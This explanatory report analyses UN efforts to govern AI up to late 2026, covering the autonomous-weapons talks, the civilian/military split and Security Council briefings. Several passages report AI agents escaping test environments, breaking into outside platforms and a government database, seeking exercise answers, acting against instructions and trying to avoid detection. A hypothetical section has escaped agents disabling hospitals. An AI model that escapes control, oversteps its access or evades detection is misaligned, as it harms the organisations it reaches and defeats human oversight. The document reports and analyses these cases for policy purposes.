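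The convention's Review Conference in Geneva, which ended early on 21 November 2026, had to decide whether to launch negotiations. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed doing so. Nearly 100 countries supported talks on binding rules, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). But the convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. The conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to make it binding, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

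The conference chair, Julien Thöni, said that states would start drafting an instrument, while Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International called the outcome "pushing the can down the road". There is some support for Thöni's view, since the old mandate covered only the elements of an instrument and the new one covers the instrument itself. It is still undecided whether the rules will be binding, which is what the treaty's supporters most needed to know.

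The 2026 target has therefore failed. In July 2023 Guterres asked states to *conclude* a treaty by 2026. ABC News also describes this as a deadline for launching negotiations, which would be easier to meet, but states have not committed to negotiating binding rules either. In a video message to the Review Conference, Guterres was still urging them to move towards such negotiations, according to *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026). He leaves office at the end of the year.

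Supporters of a treaty could pursue it elsewhere. Bruun and colleagues mention the General Assembly, where one state cannot block a text, and a separate process outside the UN, which is how the treaties on landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 were produced. China, Russia and the United States have joined neither treaty. A treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated outside the UN might have stronger terms but still not cover the armies that matter most.

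### Was the split a good idea?

One argument for keeping military AI out of the Panel's remit is that states guard defence matters closely. The United States' explanation of its 2025 vote is an example, and ABC News writes that Russia and the United States want more freedom to develop AI weapons. A Panel with a military remit would probably have met the same resistance. The votes fit this reading: the Assembly created the Panel and the Dialogue without a vote, and a few months later every text on military AI or autonomous weapons met opposition. No government gave this as its reason in the resolutions, though, and adoption without a vote does not prove that agreement depended on the clause.

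The clause excluding military AI removed one source of dispute from the civilian track, but others remained. In November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, split sharply over a Russian draft on non-military AI, the Panel and the Dialogue. According to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), the United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies, and the European Union objected that it was an attempt to influence the Compact's review before the substantive talks.

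The second argument is about expertise. Bruun and colleagues suggest that states put the military exchanges in Geneva to draw on what diplomats there had learned from a decade of talks on autonomous weapons, and that those diplomats may be better placed to avoid duplication. This is a good reason to keep the two military tracks close together, but a weaker reason to keep scientists who study general-purpose AI away from both.

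The same technology has civilian and military uses, which is an argument against dividing them between UN processes. Geiss of UNIDIR argues that companies' design and development decisions determine whether military systems are reliable and can operate within the law. Many of those companies also sell to civilians. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), France argued in September 2026 that AI makes it easier to obtain cyber, biological and chemical expertise with both peaceful and harmful uses.

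The division between forums also leaves some subjects poorly covered. The weapons convention deals mainly with the law of armed conflict, so its experts are badly placed to discuss police use of autonomous weapons or the spread of these weapons to armed groups. Bruun and colleagues found that many participants welcomed the chance to raise these questions at the Assembly's two days of consultations in New York in May 2025, which 96 states attended.

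On balance, the split between civilian and military AI is easier to defend for negotiations than for science. Armies and companies need different rules, and it makes sense for different diplomats to write them. But the technical question of whether people can reliably control a given model is the same for both.

### When a civilian AI system escapes control

Suppose a company's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, get out of their test environment and break into other organisations' computers. No army is involved and nobody intended an attack, but the damage could affect national security. The incident falls to the civilian track because neither the weapons convention nor the Assembly's talks on military AI cover it.

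In September 2026, the Scientific Panel issued a brief on AI agents and misalignment, which means AI systems pursuing aims that their developers did not intend. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the brief described an incident that July in which agents built by OpenAI escaped their testing environments, coordinated with one another and broke into an outside platform. Although the panel is limited to the non-military domain, it could report on this security failure because the system and its purpose were civilian.

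The civilian track has limited powers. The Panel reviews existing research, so it depends on what companies and outside investigators disclose, and its main reports are not allowed to prescribe policy. The Dialogue can discuss the Panel's findings, but it meets for at most two days a year. Nobody on the civilian track is responsible for coordinating an emergency response, although the Advisory Body's interim report listed this as a function of international governance.

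The case gets harder if the agents break into a military network, or if an army is running the same model when it fails. The Panel could presumably still describe how the model behaves, but a government could invoke the clause to oppose any discussion of the military consequences. States could discuss those consequences in the military talks, which have no standing scientific panel. Geiss told reporters in October that it is difficult to assess how close machines are to acting outside human control, and that AI is spreading into early warning and reconnaissance. Assessing how close they are would require evidence about both civilian and military systems.

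## What has the Security Council done about AI since 2023?

The Security Council has held at least three more formal meetings on AI since July 2023, and another on technology and conflict resolution. None has led to a resolution on AI. The most contentious meeting was on 23 September 2026, when the heads of three AI companies briefed the Council on the dangers of the most capable models. France asked for a global system to govern AI, and the United States rejected the idea.

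| Date | Format | Presidency or organisers | Subject | Briefers | Agreed text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2023 | Arria-formula meeting | Albania, United Arab Emirates | AI, hate speech and disinformation | Invited speakers | None |
| October 2024 | Presidential statement | Switzerland | Scientific developments in general | – | The statement itself |
| 19 December 2024 | Ministerial briefing | United States | AI | Guterres, Yann LeCun, Fei-Fei Li | None reported |
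| 4 April 2025 | Arria-formula meeting | Greece, France, South Korea | Safe and trustworthy AI | Invited speakers | None |
| 24 September 2025 | Open debate | South Korea | AI | Guterres, Yoshua Bengio, Yejin Choi | None reported |
| 2 September 2026 | Informal dialogue | France | Uses of AI in preventing and resolving conflict | – | None |
| 11 September 2026 | Briefing | France | Terrorism, including use of AI and drones | – | Presidential statement due |
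| 23 September 2026 | Ministerial briefing | France | Risks of frontier AI | Bengio, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Clément Delangue | None reported |
| 24 November 2026 | Open debate | Latvia | Conflict resolution and new technology | Guterres | None reported |

### The meetings up to the end of 2025

The Council "has only recently begun to explore" how AI affects peace and security, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast*. The United States convened the second formal meeting on AI in December 2024 as the main event of its presidency, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired it, according to a United Nations transcript. In *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*, Britain's deputy ambassador, James Kariuki, praised American leadership in governing AI.

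Nine months later, under President Trump, the American position had changed greatly. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, was due to chair the open debate of 24 September 2025, according to Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). According to the United Nations' *10005th Meeting (PM)*, David Lammy, Britain's deputy prime minister, warned that "super-powerful AI" was about to flood people's lives and politics, and called for "resilience". Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said that the United States would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies at "centralized control and global governance of AI". The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* contrasts this debate with the General Assembly's meeting on AI governance the next day, which left out military questions. No clause confines the Council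 to civilian AI, so its members can discuss a targeting system and a commercial chatbot in the same meeting.

On 31 December 2025, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued a joint statement on AI and international security. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* describes it as recognising both AI's potential and the risks of irresponsible use. Although the wording is mild, only four of the Council's fifteen members signed it, whereas a presidential statement would have needed all fifteen to agree.

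The Council's agreed texts have come closest to addressing AI when dealing with other subjects. The presidential statement of October 2024 was about science in general. On 11 September 2026, 25 years after the 9/11 attacks, members were due to adopt their first presidential statement on terrorism in five years. The talks were tense, partly because of new language on technology, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) of that day. The Council has had permanent counter-terrorism machinery since 2001. If members struggle to agree on a few phrases about technology even there, a text devoted to AI would probably be harder still.

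### Why France brought frontier AI to the Council

The briefing of 23 September 2026 was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired it. He later explained in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (Puel, 2026) that his reasons were the serious accidents that summer with models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which happened although both companies had promised to secure their models better.

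The best-documented incident, which the UN's Scientific Panel had just described, is the July break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to share. Barrot wrote that the agents were looking for the answers to the exercise they had been set. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached other organisations' real systems during tests. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

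France also argued that frontier AI is the Council's business because AI makes dangerous expertise easier to obtain. This argument has a firmer basis in the Council's past work than the one about accidents. In resolution 1540 of 2004, the Council required every state to stop terrorists and other non-state actors from acquiring nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. A tool that helps such people make a weapon raises the same concern.

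In 2023, Russia complained that nobody had given a concrete example linking AI to international security. The accidents provide such examples, though they are weaker evidence of a threat to peace. The agents stole test answers and gained access to data, which is serious, but no state came close to using force in response. Barrot's argument depends on what a more capable system might do next time. He also thought it naive to assume that governments had heard about every incident.

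### What the four briefers wanted

Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the Scientific Panel, told the Council that AI agents built by leading companies had acted against instructions and tried to avoid detection. He said the agents took actions "that would be crimes if committed by a human". He acknowledged that many people suspect the companies' warnings are a marketing stunt, but said independent experts had confirmed the behaviour.

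Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that all four briefers wanted better reporting of incidents but proposed different systems. Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted incidents reported and classified quickly, with secure channels through which governments, operators of critical infrastructure and experts could warn one another. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed a notification system for incidents that matter to global security. Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, went furthest, suggesting that companies be required to share full agent traces, the step-by-step logs of what an agent did. A confidential notice to a government would satisfy Amodei's proposal as reported, but outside researchers could learn much more from full traces.

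In 2026, Altman and Amodei, the chief executives of two of the largest AI developers, both asked for common international standards for testing models. Amodei's colleague Jack Clark had told the Council in 2023 that no such standards existed. Amodei also asked for verification systems so that states could check whether others were keeping their commitments.

The briefers differed more on who should be able to stop a company. Bengio called for licensing of frontier AI, which would require developers to get permission. He rejected the idea that companies are trapped in a race: "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can." Altman said that companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can align it, monitor it and keep it safe. That standard is demanding, but in the accounts of his speech he did not say who should judge the evidence. If developers judge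 it themselves, the standard adds little to what companies have already promised. Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

Delangue worried about concentrated power as well as powerful AI. He wanted more open-source tools, so that defenders and poorer countries would have capabilities that a few companies now control, and he objected to science-fiction imagery that frightens the public. His company had defended itself with a Chinese model because it had fewer restrictions than American ones, according to Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026). The example supports his position on cyber defence but leaves the question open for biology, where an unrestricted model could help an attacker and a defender may need months to produce a vaccine. Each executive's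 position also suits his business, since Hugging Face depends on open models and the other two companies sell access to closed ones.

Most of these requests don't need the Security Council. A technical organisation could write the tests, and national regulators could issue licences. Amodei's ban is the exception. The Council could build on resolution 1540 by requiring states to stop non-state actors from using AI to make biological weapons.

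### The permanent members disagree

Barrot argued that the ability to understand, assess and control AI must keep pace with its development. He urged states to write rules together within the UN and to set up a global governance mechanism, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language account, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026). Britain's foreign secretary said that governments had to ensure that AI was safe and AI companies were transparent. He also said that people would get the full benefit of AI only if it was regulated.

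Kratsios, again speaking for the United States, said that rapid progress at the frontier was no reason to pause. He accepted that countries could talk, but warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", the Center on International Cooperation reports. His position was slightly softer than his blanket rejection a year earlier, but it ruled out the mechanism France wanted.

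China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for solidarity and for equal weight on development and security. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) summarised China's position as a call for shared global governance. Russia's deputy representative agreed that people must keep control of AI, but said that each state should decide on its own controls and that any international dialogue should be among governments and proceed by consensus. Russia took a similar position in 2023, when it opposed supranational oversight.

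The United States and Russia would therefore likely veto a binding Council measure on frontier AI, for different reasons. China might support a measure in principle but object to its terms, since in 2023 it wanted each country to be free to govern AI in its own way. Governments can still agree on parts of the problem outside the Council. The Center on International Cooperation noted that the United States and China reached a narrow deal on AI incidents that same week. The United States seems to object to global institutions while remaining open to practical cooperation with a rival.

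### Guterres's call for a framework

Guterres spoke to the Council again on 24 November 2026, in an open debate on resolving conflicts at a time of rapid technological change. He asked states to agree on common baselines for frontier AI systems, methods of evaluating and verifying risks, and the safeguards those risks require. He said they should also work towards a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, with "credible and independent oversight", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The day before, he had asked countries to develop such a framework within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

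The deadline would fall in late 2027, shortly after the General Assembly begins its review of the Global Digital Compact. Guterres will have left office by then, so his successor would have to meet it, and the review would be a natural occasion to do so.

Guterres wanted states to build this cooperation through the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, which both belong to the Assembly's civilian track. He said the Council had a "special duty" to prevent competition over technology from destabilising peace, but he did not ask it to write the framework. He also told the Council that the line between civilian and military technology was blurring, yet neither the Panel nor the Dialogue is allowed to deal with AI for military purposes. Unless states changed that restriction, a framework from these bodies would cover only a frontier model's civilian uses.

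In 2023 he had welcomed calls for a new UN entity and named three models for it. In Xinhua's account of the November speech, he did not name an organisation to carry out the oversight. He compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy. He said people trust those technologies because governments hold their makers to account.

He saw three particular dangers to peace: AI on the battlefield, AI-driven falsehoods, and an uncontrolled race among companies and countries. He counted data centres' use of energy and water and the rush for critical minerals as part of that race.

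### Five gaps in how the Council works

Two weeks before France's briefing, a research centre at New York University published an analysis of the Council's difficulties with AI, the Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired*. Its starting point is that the Council's founders built it to deal with identifiable actors whose conduct others could trace to them. Conflicts that involve AI often include private companies, algorithms that outsiders cannot inspect, and attacks whose origin is disputed. The centre identified five practical gaps:

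1. The Council has no structured access to technical expertise on AI. Outside experts do speak to it, but mostly when the country holding the presidency chooses AI as a subject.
2. Members do not consistently consider AI in the files on particular countries, where the Council does much of its work on sanctions and peacekeeping.
3. Existing mechanisms struggle to establish who is responsible for harm that AI makes possible.
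4. The Council has not worked out when AI could amount to a threat to the peace under Article 39.
5. The Council lags behind the rest of the UN in using AI for its own work, such as mediation, early warning and monitoring sanctions.

The centre proposed that the Council adapt what it already has, because the permanent members do not agree enough to create a new subsidiary body or agenda item. The Council could hold regular briefings on AI, ask that reports on each country cover AI-related risks, have its expert mechanisms look for violations that technology makes possible, and clarify how AI relates to Article 39.

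This approach lets members start without settling who governs AI. A panel monitoring an arms embargo could report on targeting software as well as rifles. The Council already sometimes handles technology under other subjects. On 29 October 2026 it debated drones, autonomous vessels and cyberattacks as part of maritime security, according to that day's *Security Council LIVE* (2026) from Global Issues.

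Council members have also formed an informal expert group on technology, peace and security, which first met on 18 November 2026, as Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reported on the day of Guterres's speech. The group resembles the working group that Yi Zeng suggested in 2023. Whether it closes the Council's gap in expertise depends on technical experts attending regularly and all fifteen members using their advice. An informal group cannot bind anyone, which may be why members were able to form it.

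Adaptation works best for wars already on the Council's agenda. Members would have no country file, sanctions panel or peacekeeping mission through which to take up an accident at an AI company, so they would have to start from Article 39, the least developed of the five areas.

### A company's AI does harm across borders

The following case is hypothetical, and its steps are reasoned from the UN Charter. A company in state A tests AI agents, which escape onto rented computers in state B and disable hospital networks in states C and D, and patients die. The company did not intend the attack, and A's government did not know about the test.

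Getting a meeting would be fairly easy. Any UN member can bring a situation to the Council, and the Secretary-General can raise a matter that he thinks may threaten peace. Adding the issue to the agenda is a procedural decision, so nobody could veto it. The meeting could take place within days, perhaps hours.

Establishing the facts would be the first difficulty. C knows what happened to its hospitals, but the agents' logs and the model are in A. The Council can order an investigation, but permanent members have treated such decisions as open to veto since 1945. Under the Charter, a party to a dispute must abstain from votes on its peaceful settlement, which would include this one. But if A were a permanent member, it could argue that it had no dispute with C because a private company had caused the harm. An investigation might then depend on A's consent, or on what the company chose to publish.

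Article 39 would be less of an obstacle than it looks, because it requires a "threat to the peace" but does not require that a state caused it. In 2014 the Council found that the Ebola outbreak in West Africa was a threat to international peace and security. Members could reason in the same way about AI agents that were still spreading. If the company had already shut the agents down, members would need to argue that similar systems elsewhere posed the threat. That finding would be much broader and would alarm governments with an AI industry.

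A permanent member could still veto the finding, because it need not abstain from a vote under Article 39 even when its own company is involved. Many of the leading AI developers are in the United States and China, so the states with the most to lose from a finding would often be able to block it. The same accident at a company in a country without a veto could have a different outcome.

If the finding passed, the Council would have to decide what to require, and of whom. Sanctions on A would make little sense if A had done nothing wrong, and international law does not normally treat a private company's acts as those of its home state. C could argue that A had failed to take reasonable care, but states have not agreed on what a careful government should demand of an AI developer. The Council could act against the company directly, such as by freezing its assets, but that would punish an accident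 with a tool the Council has mostly used against people and firms that support armed groups or banned weapons programmes.

A general order would fit better. The Council could require all states to license dangerous tests, keep logs and notify others of escapes, much as it required them to act against terrorist financing in 2001. It would not have to blame anyone to do this. But the order would govern AI globally by binding decision, which the United States has rejected and which conflicts with Russia's insistence on national controls. Given the positions states held in September 2026, the most likely result is a meeting and perhaps a statement of concern, but no investigation or binding measures.

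### Should the Council have a larger role?

Unlike any other UN process on AI, the Council can meet at short notice, deal with civilian and military systems together, and bind every member state. If AI agents were disabling hospitals, the annual Global Dialogue would be of little help. The incidents of 2026 make the need for a body with these powers easier to see than it was in 2023.

The veto is the most serious obstacle to a larger Council role, because it protects the governments with the most influence over frontier developers. Supporters of a larger role can reply that no agreement on frontier AI will work without those governments anyway. If the United States and China agreed on something, such as the ban on AI-assisted biological weapons, the Council could make it binding on every country much faster than a treaty could. That is a good reason to keep the Council available but not to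 rely on it, since the reply assumes an agreement that does not exist.

Even if the Security Council agreed fully, it would be making rules for 178 states that have no vote on them. Open debates are some improvement on closed meetings because they let other states speak, but those states still have no part in the decision. Switzerland suggested in 2023 that the General Assembly's legal work should guide the Council, which would address this objection better. However, the Council would then have little to apply for some time, because the Assembly's civilian bodies cannot make rules.

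In 2023 Brazil warned against treating AI too broadly as a security matter. That warning has become weaker in one respect, because an AI agent breaking into a foreign government's database is plainly a possible security problem, whatever the system's original purpose. But it has also gained force, because by November 2026 Guterres was bringing data centres' water use and the concentration of economic power before the Council. These may cause conflict, but so may much else in economic life, and most of the countries affected are not Council members.

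The case for a larger Council role is therefore strongest for emergencies and weapons of mass destruction, where the Council has experience and powers that others lack. A standing procedure for reporting serious cross-border incidents to its members would be a reasonable first step. All four briefers wanted better incident reporting, and the United States and China have already made a narrow deal on it. The procedure would give members some evidence before they voted, though it would not overcome a veto.
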